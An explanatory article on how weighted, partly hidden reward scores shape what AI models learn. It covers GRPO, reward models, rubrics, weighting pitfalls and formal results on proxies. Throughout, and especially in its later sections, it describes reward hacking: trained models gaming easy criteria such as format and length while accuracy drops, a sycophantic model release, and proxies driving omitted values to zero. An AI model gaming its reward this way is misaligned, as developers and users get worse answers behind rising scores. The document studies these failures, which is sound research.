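# How combined and partly hidden scoring shapes what AI systems optimise for

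## What is a combined score, and who knows its weights?

A combined score is a single number calculated from several measurements of the same thing. Each measurement is a criterion, such as correctness, brevity or engagement, and its weight is the number that sets how much it counts. University league tables work this way, as do many of the scores that developers use to train AI systems, rank models, or choose which posts or products a website shows first. A league table only ranks universities, but training changes the system so that it scores higher. If engagement has a large weight, training will push the system towards engaging answers, even if nobody intended that.

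### How a score becomes behaviour

The clearest cases are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and first learns to do so by predicting the next token in huge collections of writing. Developers then refine it with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it tries. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns a prompt or a situation into behaviour. In a chatbot the policy is the language model, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), and it usually receives a score only once the response is complete.

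OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw, describes the training procedure. The model writes several responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them, then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the higher-rated ones and fewer like the lower-rated ones. The model develops habits from these small adjustments over many thousands of prompts.

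The grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be a person, but people are too slow to rate every response in a long training run, so developers mostly automate the job. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. For mathematics or programming, a short program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Where no such check exists, developers often train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. People or another AI system pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. It can then score responses that nobody has compared. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 66,000 such pairs to train the helpfulness reward model for its reasoning model R1, and the preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model, not from people.

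A developer can also ask a language model to act as judge and grade responses. Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge marks each criterion yes or no and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. If a rubric gives 5 points for a correct diagnosis, 3 for naming the risks of treatment and 2 for plain language, a response that gets the diagnosis right in plain language but leaves out the risks scores 7 out of 10.

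The score then has to become an adjustment to the model. One of the commonest methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that work, 16 for R1) and the grader scores them all. GRPO then works out each response's advantage, meaning how far its score lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

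$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses, and std is the standard deviation. If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, with the strongest push on the best and the worst. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training also makes a good sentence in a bad response less likely.

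Only differences within the group affect the advantages. Four responses that score 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 get the same advantages as the four above, because dividing by the spread magnifies small differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions on which the responses hardly vary. Some researchers leave out the division for that reason. But then a question that nearly every response gets wrong has less influence on training, even though the rare success on it may be the most useful response to learn from.

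### Adding the criteria up

GRPO needs one number per response, so a developer with several criteria must first combine their scores. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which each criterion's score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added.

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

Yang and colleagues find that current practice mostly uses weighted sums with fixed weights, although a sum doesn't show which criterion earned the points. In an invented example, a company scores its chatbot's answers on accuracy, user engagement, and how much it expects such answers to add to its market share. Which answers score highest depends heavily on the weights.

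| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Engagement | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Market share | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Combined score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Combined score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A scores higher when accuracy has a weight of 0.6, but B scores higher when that weight is 0.4. If A and B were the whole group, GRPO would give the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The company would therefore teach opposite habits under the two sets of weights, using the same answers and measurements. If engagement and market share split the remaining weight equally, the higher-scoring answer changes at an accuracy weight of exactly 0.5. The advantages stay at +1 and −1 however small the gap between the scores, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 push the model equally hard in opposite directions.

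Engagement and market share are also proxies, measurable things that stand in for what the company wants, or should want, from an answer. Most criteria are proxies to some degree. DeepSeek wanted R1's written reasoning to be readable, and measured the proportion of words in the target language. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a proxy for whether an answer had served the user. Even a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem is a proxy if the aim is sound reasoning, since a lucky guess also passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between a response's true value and its measured score the proxy gap.

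R1 is a good example of a combined score in real use because DeepSeek published the formula. In the first experiment, which produced R1-Zero, the score was the sum of accuracy and format rewards, weighted equally. A response earned the format reward by putting its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek added the language measure for R1 because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. The new term slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

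### Who knows the weights

Combined scores are often called opaque. Their weights may be unknown to the model, its developers, the public or the people who rate responses, for different reasons in each case.

Developers do not usually tell the model the weights. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it told the model in the prompt to put its reasoning and answer inside tags, but not that format counted as much as accuracy. The weights still shape the model because they affect each training update. In the example above, lowering the accuracy weight from 0.6 to 0.4 changes B's advantage from −1 to +1, so the policy becomes more likely to write answers like B, even though it receives no list of criteria. A score shapes a policy whether or not the model has beliefs about what graders reward, though models can form such beliefs, and researchers at OpenAI have measured how much these beliefs influence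 a model's answers.

Developers themselves may be unable to read the weights when the grader is a reward model. A reward model learns from comparisons how much politeness, length or accuracy should count, and what it learns is spread across millions or billions of internal parameters. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call these scores opaque because the developer sees a number and cannot easily tell why it is high or low. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public collection of human comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the labels carried no information about quality. The reward model's scores still tracked the length of the response, although nobody had put a weight on length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for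 a model trained on the original labels.

Rubrics are meant to fix this, and a developer can read a rubric's weights, but a person may not have chosen them. In some of the training runs in *Focal Reward* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-4o assigned the weights before training began, with a separate set for every question in the data. Anyone on the project could have looked up any of these weights, but it is unclear whether anyone could have reviewed them all.

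The public usually knows even less. OpenAI says that its set of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shape the finished model's behaviour, and it names some of the criteria: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published guidelines, and whether users like them. It doesn't give the weights. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds a similar gap for human ratings: technical reports often justify only partly, or not at all, the choice of what raters should judge and how to pool their answers. DeepSeek was more open, but one term in its formula for R1 is the output of reward models, and readers can't see what that term favours even though they know how it enters the sum.

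That leaves the raters, whose choices a reward model learns from. If they could state how much accuracy or tone counted in their judgements, developers could compare those statements with what the reward model had learned, but raters may not be able to. In another part of his study, Wu had 50 people read pairs of AI responses, pick the better one and explain why. On one trial in five, the page asking for the explanation showed the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of 200 such trials, and some defended the response they had rejected. One participant had picked a sensible answer about why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

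This fits an older line of research in psychology. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, trace it to work in the 1970s by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose participants could not correctly say what had influenced their choices. Other researchers of that period asked people for the weights they had used and compared these with weights estimated from their decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer consider the early methods too crude to settle the question, and a larger, more careful study has since found people's reports much more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and traffic, and then report how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation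 between the reported weights and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second. For films it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

These results can be reconciled. Wu tested whether people keep track of which text they chose, which is different from knowing their weights. Morris and colleagues showed people the attributes on screen, whereas a rater comparing two paragraphs of unfamiliar text must first work out what the attributes are. Raters probably know their own weights fairly well when they work from a written list of criteria, and less well when they only answer "which is better?" In the second case, they may sometimes have no stable weights. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,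 argue that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### When a higher score means a worse result

Reward hacking is the name for what happens when training raises the measured score while the system gets worse at what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal treatment. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns on the proxy, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average on the true objective. The proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

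$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and damages the real goal.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose score is a weighted sum. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans. It scores 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the kitchen, which is worth 3 against 2.5 for the other two rooms together. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead, the equal weights would do no harm, because any two rooms would be worth more than any one. The same problem arises with answers A and B. If the company really wants weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 but trains with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the two sets of weights rank a policy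 that writes A and a policy that writes B in opposite orders, even though every criterion is legitimate and every measurement is correct.

Safe mismatches like the two-point kitchen are fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may act at random, as language models do, a pair of scores is safe only if both rank all policies identically or one rates every policy the same. A policy's average score is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each scoring rule corresponds to one direction in the space of possible behaviour. Unless two rules share a direction, some small change in behaviour raises one score and lowers the other. Therefore, where the criteria can vary independently, a score whose weights are out of proportion to the intended ones forms a hackable pair with the intended score.

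Skalse and colleagues concede that this demanding standard may be too strict. A pair counts as hackable if a bad path exists, even if training never takes it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the standard as too restrictive and argues that a definition should also separate reasonable proxies from scores that never had anything to do with the goal, and specify how low the true result must fall to count as hacking.

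Because nearly every proxy fails the strict test, Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either which policies training can reach or how hard it optimises. DeepSeek limited how hard it optimised R1. It found that long training on the reward models' preference scores could lead to reward hacking, so it used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

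## What is lost when several measures become one number?

A weighted sum keeps a response's total score but not the individual scores that produced it. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity gets 0.5, and so does an answer that scores 0.5 on both. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression. Many different behaviours end up with the same score, so training doesn't favour one over another. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score from a flawed grader. In the accuracy and clarity example, the loss does no harm if the developer values both answers equally, but developers often prefer the balanced one.

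### Balanced answers that no weights select

Suppose a policy can answer a question in three ways. Answer A is completely accurate but impossible to follow, B is perfectly clear but wrong, and C is moderately accurate and moderately clear. Their scores, written as (accuracy, clarity), are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4).

One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three answers are on it, because switching between any two of them raises the score on one criterion and lowers it on the other.

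Now give accuracy a weight of $w$ and clarity a weight of $1-w$. A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$, and C scores 0.4 whatever the weights are. Since $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1, the larger of them is at least 0.5:

$$\max(w,\; 1-w) \;\ge\; 0.5 \;>\; 0.4$$

So C never wins. A developer who dislikes A could gradually lower the weight on accuracy, but at 0.5 the best answer would jump straight from A to B. If C scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would win at any accuracy weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph with accuracy on one axis and clarity on the other, the straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and a balanced answer has to lie beyond that line to win. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe options like C as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, where no weighted sum can rank them highest.

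However, a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on each criterion, which beats C on both. If only averages over many responses matter, C is not on the Pareto front, so no Pareto-optimal option is lost when the weighted sum rejects it. In general, if a policy can choose at random, every point on the Pareto front of possible averages is best, or tied for best, under some set of weights. But the even mixture of A and B can only tie for best. With equal weights, always writing A, always writing B and every mixture of the two all score 0.5, so the score does nothing to keep the policy balanced. With a weight of 0.51 on accuracy, the best policy is to write A every time.

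An average works when a good result in one place makes up for a bad one elsewhere. This is true of electricity use, since an answer that uses a lot can be offset by one that uses little. It isn't true of medical questions when each person receives only one answer. Under the even mixture, half the readers would get an accurate text they couldn't follow, and the other half would get a clear falsehood. If an answer is only as useful as its weaker quality, A and B are both worth 0, so the mixture also averages 0, while C is worth 0.4.

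The same difficulty arises with a single criterion. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 points with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Someone might reasonably want the reliable policy, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average, so it favours the other, which averages 5.5.

### Stated weights and actual influence

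A criterion's effect on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight, though people usually read the weight as the criterion's importance. If all the answers are equally clear, clarity can't affect their ranking, however large its weight.

For uncorrelated criteria, the variance of a weighted sum (the square of its standard deviation) splits neatly into one part for each criterion:

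$$\text{Var}(r) = w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + \dots + w_K^2\sigma_K^2$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of criterion $k$. If accuracy and clarity each have a weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.03, then accuracy contributes 0.0225 to the variance and clarity 0.000225, a ratio of 100 to 1. Although the weights are equal, the resulting ranking depends almost entirely on accuracy. To give the two criteria equal influence, the developer would have to weight clarity ten times as heavily as accuracy.

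Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate the problem with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications have 49 times as much influence as teaching. The dean could rescale the measures so that all three have the same variance, but correlation can still make their influence unequal. Suppose people who teach well also tend to do more administration, with a correlation of 0.7, and neither is related to publishing. Teaching and administration then reinforce each other in the total, and each has almost three times the influence of publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publishing hardly counts, even though the stated weights are equal.

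Paruolo and colleagues then tested real indices. They measured each indicator's influence by estimating how much the variance of the overall score would fall, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20, but its share of the total influence was only 0.09. Employers' opinions had half the weight of citations but more influence. Fixing employers' opinions would have cut the variance by 54%, compared with 38% for citations. In the Shanghai ranking, the indicators' influence was closer to their stated weights. The weights were 0.10 or 0.20, and the shares of influence were between 0.14 and 0.19.

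In the most striking case, the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009, the four weights ran from 0.11 for school enrolment to 0.33 for life expectancy and for income, yet all four indicators had about the same influence. Countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others. In such cases, Paruolo and colleagues write, the weights are "little more than cosmetic". Almost any weights would have produced a similar ranking.

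Choosing better weights may not solve this. For five indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would have given each indicator its stated importance. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, which would take points away for good performance.

A weight with little influence can still do harm, because the ratio of two weights sets the rate at which one criterion can make up for another. In the accuracy and clarity example, a gain of 0.1 in clarity raises the score as much as a gain of 0.1 in accuracy. Few answers currently differ that much in clarity, but if training produced some that did, clarity would gain influence without any change to the formula. Influence therefore depends on the weights and on what is being compared, which is this year's universities in a league table and the responses to one prompt in GRPO.

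### What happens to criteria left out

A criterion that is missing from the formula has a weight of zero. Economists have studied the consequences in workplaces, and the standard model is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's, from 1991. In it, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and pay rises in a straight line with measured performance on each. Work on one task makes work on the other more of a burden. Ederer, Holden and Meyer build on this model to study random weights in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018). They summarise the 1991 model's main result as the effort-substitution problem, in which raising the reward for one task usually draws effort away from the other.

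An invented case shows how strong the effect can be. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rates of pay for the two tasks and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the employee's efforts, and suppose that effort costs the employee $\tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1e_2$. The last term makes the tasks substitutes. An employee who maximises pay minus this cost will choose

$$e_1 = \frac{a_1 - 0.5\,a_2}{0.75}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{a_2 - 0.5\,a_1}{0.75}$$

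as long as neither is negative. With both rates at 1, the employee puts 0.67 into each task. If the employer raises the first rate to 1.5, effort on the second task halves to 0.33. At a rate of 2 it falls to zero, although the second task pays exactly what it did before.

An employer who can't measure a task can't pay for it, and has to rely on the employee's willingness to do it. Strong rewards for measured work will reduce that willingness. Ederer and colleagues explain that the employer may therefore do better with weak incentives on every task, even the ones that are easy to measure.

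*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the design of reward functions for AI as closely related to this kind of problem. A language model doesn't get tired, so effort isn't the scarce resource, but criteria can compete for others, such as space. A short answer may not have room for both a full explanation and every warning, and a website can show only so many posts on a screen. When criteria don't compete, improving one doesn't require giving up another, as when a correction makes a program both faster and easier to read.

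Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a theorem about AI systems. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are too limited for all of them to be high at once. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

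Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. The users' limited attention and the limited space on the page mean that the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement quality, and 6 each for diversity and well-being. One possible path looks like this:

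| | Revenue + engagement quality (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Partway (5 on each attribute) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone checking at the halfway point would conclude that the proxy was working well. After that, each gain in the proxy lowers the true value, and the site ends up worse than it began.

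The first theorem explains the zero in the bottom row. If the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine can trade a little of any attribute still above that level for more of something in the proxy.

That might still be an acceptable result, but the second theorem gives conditions under which maximising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to or below any chosen level, however low. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The theorem holds for any method of optimisation and any proxy that leaves something out and rewards more of everything it includes. Its main condition is that the possible states of the world that are at least as good as a given level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing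 returns are a typical reason, because the tenth unit of revenue is worth less than the first, while the last remaining unit of well-being is worth a great deal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that without this condition the guarantee of harm fails.

The theorem describes the eventual outcome, under assumptions that real systems may not meet. It assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. In the recommender example this stops being true at zero, so the true value falls only to 14.1. Many omitted attributes also have a natural floor, or improve along with the measured ones. The theorem also doesn't predict how long the good phase lasts, which a developer deciding when to stop training would most like to know.

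Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. First, if the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes. Second, the person could keep revising the proxy to cover what matters most at the time. This produces steady improvement if the machine moves slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. Combining the two methods could lead to the best possible state.

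Adding a criterion can also do damage if the criterion matters only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system with an intermediate goal and a final goal. The proxy gives a large reward $M$ for reaching the final goal, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can receive more. If the proxy also gives $M/20$ for each step spent at the intermediate goal, and the wait is much longer than twenty steps, the best policy changes from pursuing the final goal to staying at the intermediate one, which yields more reward on average.

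### Can one number ever be enough?

These problems have led to a dispute about whether a single score is the right foundation for AI. In *Reward is enough*, four researchers at the AI company DeepMind argued that it is (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to keep other squirrels from stealing them. Their best evidence from AI is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

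"Reward is Enough" says less about multiple criteria. It notes that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and it treats learning with several objectives as a special case that a general method would cover. It also separates its hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as a reward. Its own claim is about which abilities appear when a system pursues some reward in a rich enough environment. AlphaZero supports that claim, but its designers had no criteria to trade off, because winning is the whole aim in Go.

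Vamplew and colleagues replied that a system should receive a separate score for each criterion. They argued that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that can handle lists can also handle single numbers, but not the reverse. Weighted sums miss options like C, as shown above. They also can't express a strict priority, such as "safety first, and helpfulness only to break ties", because with any finite weight on safety, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a small loss of safety. A system that has learned about each criterion separately can also adapt quickly when the weights change, and it can report which trade-off led to a bad decision.

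Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. Their mathematical objections are sound but apply only to particular ways of combining criteria. Their broader claim, that systems with several rewards would be safer, rests on design principles rather than experiments. They also concede that separate scores would not guarantee control over a system more intelligent than people.

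Skalse and Abate studied Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. They proved that if a single Markovian reward reproduces the whole of a ranking of policies based on their average scores on several criteria, then some weighted sum of those criteria does too. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward can therefore reproduce a strict priority among criteria, a ranking by the weakest criterion, a count of how many targets a policy meets, or the rule "maximise this, provided that stays above a threshold".

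For example, suppose a developer ranks policies by the lower of their average scores on the two measures. Always writing answer A scores 0, as does always writing answer B, while an even mixture scores 0.5 and should rank first. But whatever single reward the developer gives each answer, the mixture earns the average of the two rewards, which can't be higher than both.

The result depends on what it means to express a goal. If a developer wants a particular policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, some reward makes that policy the best. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy. The reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, since the developer will usually end up with one of them.

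*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a single reward to represent a set of preferences. Four are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. The most relevant axiom here is independence, which means that someone who prefers X to Y should still prefer X when both are mixed in equal proportion with the same third option.

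Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a threshold can break this axiom. For example, a company might want as much engagement as possible, provided that its chatbot's average accuracy is at least 0.8. Policy X has an accuracy of 0.8 and engagement of 0.4, while policy Y has an accuracy of 0.7 and engagement of 0.8. The company prefers X because Y falls below the threshold. But suppose half of all conversations go to a third policy, with an accuracy of 0.9 and engagement of 0.4. The mix with X then averages 0.85 for accuracy and 0.4 for engagement, while the mix with Y averages 0.8 and 0.6. Both mixes meet the threshold, so the company now prefers Y, which gives more engagement.

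People can accept all of this mathematics and still disagree about whether the company's goal is reasonable. Someone who regards independence as part of rationality can say that the goal is badly formed, but organisations often set limits on average error rates, and it seems odd to call them irrational. If such goals are legitimate, a single fixed reward can't represent every legitimate goal. Skalse and Abate point out that reinforcement learning can still pursue many of these goals with specialised methods that keep the criteria separate and combine their averages during training.

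The limits are narrower for a chatbot than the dispute might suggest. A grader usually sees the whole response before scoring it, so it doesn't have to add the criteria up. It could score each answer by its weaker quality, in which case A and B would get 0, C would get 0.4, and training would favour C. Skalse and Abate allow for this kind of exception when they discuss attitudes to risk. If each situation can be reached by only one route, as when a model writes a text one token at a time, a designer can transform the final score in any way. They consider the exception unimportant in general because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, but a grader that sees the finished text has the knowledge it needs. A designer can therefore use one number to reward balance within each response, but not to rank policies by the balance of their averages or to enforce a limit on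 an average error rate while maximising something else.

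## Why does training favour the easiest criterion, even when every criterion is sound?

Training can only reinforce responses that the policy already writes, so it may not reach good behaviour even when that behaviour would earn the highest score. If a policy can earn points for brevity from the start but solves a problem only occasionally, most of the reinforcement goes to brevity. The policy then writes more short answers and fewer serious attempts, and it can end up worse at the task than before training. Several research groups described this failure in 2026, mostly in models trained with GRPO.

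### Equal scores for different answers

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems and scored responses on accuracy, format and length. Each criterion was worth up to 1 point, with equal weights. A correct answer that ignores the format and runs too long scores 1 point, the same as a wrong answer that has the right format but runs too long. A wrong answer with the right format and an acceptable length scores 2 points, more than the correct answer.

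GRPO loses more information when it divides by the group's spread. In *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) considered two responses judged on two yes-or-no criteria, so that each response scores 0, 1 or 2 in total. The score pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same advantages, −0.71 for the lower response and +0.71 for the higher. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; the population version gives −1 and +1.) Liu and colleagues argue that (0, 2) should push the policy harder than (0, 1), because the better response met both criteria rather than one.

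When all the responses score the same, the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose that two of three responses are correct but badly formatted, and the third is wrong but well formatted. Each scores 1, so all three advantages are zero, and the update does not reinforce the two correct answers.

The problem remains even with finer measurements. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026, *BalCapRLa*) trained models at Apple to write image captions. They scored the captions on continuous scales for correctness, completeness and quality of language, and proved that GRPO still can't distinguish captions with the same total score.

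The bias towards the easy criterion comes from how often the policy meets each criterion. If correctness and good formatting are worth the same, the score itself favours neither.

### How the easy criterion takes over

Suppose a policy can answer a problem in two ways. It can work through the problem, which produces a long answer that is correct 30% of the time, or it can guess in a few words, which we assume is never correct. Correctness and brevity are worth 1 point each. A guess always scores 1 and a worked answer averages 0.3, so training makes guesses more common.

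That change also makes correct answers rarer, and training needs them to reverse it. When 90% of responses are worked attempts, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing at least one correct answer. When only 10% are, the chance falls to 22%. In the remaining groups, training has no correct answer to reinforce. A brief, correct answer would earn 2 points, but training can't encourage one until the policy writes it. Yuan and colleagues call this trap shortcut lock-in.

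In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, the average score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 in only five training steps, from step 35 to step 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length must therefore have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. Responses scoring (0, 1, 1), which were wrong but earned full marks for format and length, soon dominated, and the average response became much shorter.

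The length criterion gave full marks for anything up to 2,800 tokens, so it didn't require such short answers. Beyond that it gave fewer marks, up to the limit of 3,000, where generation stopped. But a response cut off at the limit also failed the format check, because it never closed its tags. A long attempt at a hard problem therefore risked two easy points for one difficult point.

Yuan and colleagues then measured the effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 problems with equal weights and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. The figures below are averages over the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

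| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 |
| Format | 25.6 | 94.4 |
| Length | 56.4 | 94.2 |
| Average of the three | 46.0 | 75.4 |

A developer who watched only the combined score would have considered this run a success. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a difficult American school competition, from 26.0% to 6.8%. That test has only 30 problems, and the result comes from a single training run. But accuracy also fell from 86.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

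The easy criterion can concern content as well as presentation. Yuan and colleagues trained other models to answer questions from retrieved passages, giving equal weight to correctness and to citations that support the text. On the ELI5 question set, the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one failure, the passages contained the right answer, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, cited the relevant document and never gave the name. Both scores improved on the ASQA question set, so the two criteria did not conflict on every task.

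### A mathematical model with two criteria

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, reduced the problem to a case simple enough for a proof, with one prompt, one primary criterion and one secondary criterion, each of which a response either meets or doesn't. If correctness is primary and brevity is secondary, for example, the policy chooses between a short guess, a worked solution and a useless action that meets neither criterion.

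Two probabilities determine the outcome. The compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that a response meets both criteria, and it is the same for guesses and worked solutions. A guess that doesn't meet both is brief but wrong. A worked solution that doesn't meet both is correct but long with probability $\rho$, the primary success rate, and otherwise meets neither. A guess therefore always earns credit for brevity, whereas a worked solution may earn nothing.

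Let $f(1,0)$ be the combined score of a response that is correct but long, $f(0,1)$ the score of one that is brief but wrong, and so on. The average scores are

$$\text{guess: } \; \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta) f(0,1)$$

$$\text{worked solution: } \; \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta)\big[\rho f(1,0) + (1-\rho) f(0,0)\big]$$

Suppose the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats the two criteria alike, so that $f(0,1) = f(1,0)$. Subtracting the second line from the first then gives

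$$\text{gap} = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The guess has the higher average score even if the worked solution nearly always succeeds, because a short answer always meets the brevity criterion. The figures below use $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| | Short guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting both criteria | 0.10 | 0.10 |
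| Chance of being brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chance of being correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Chance of meeting neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average score, 1 point per criterion | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

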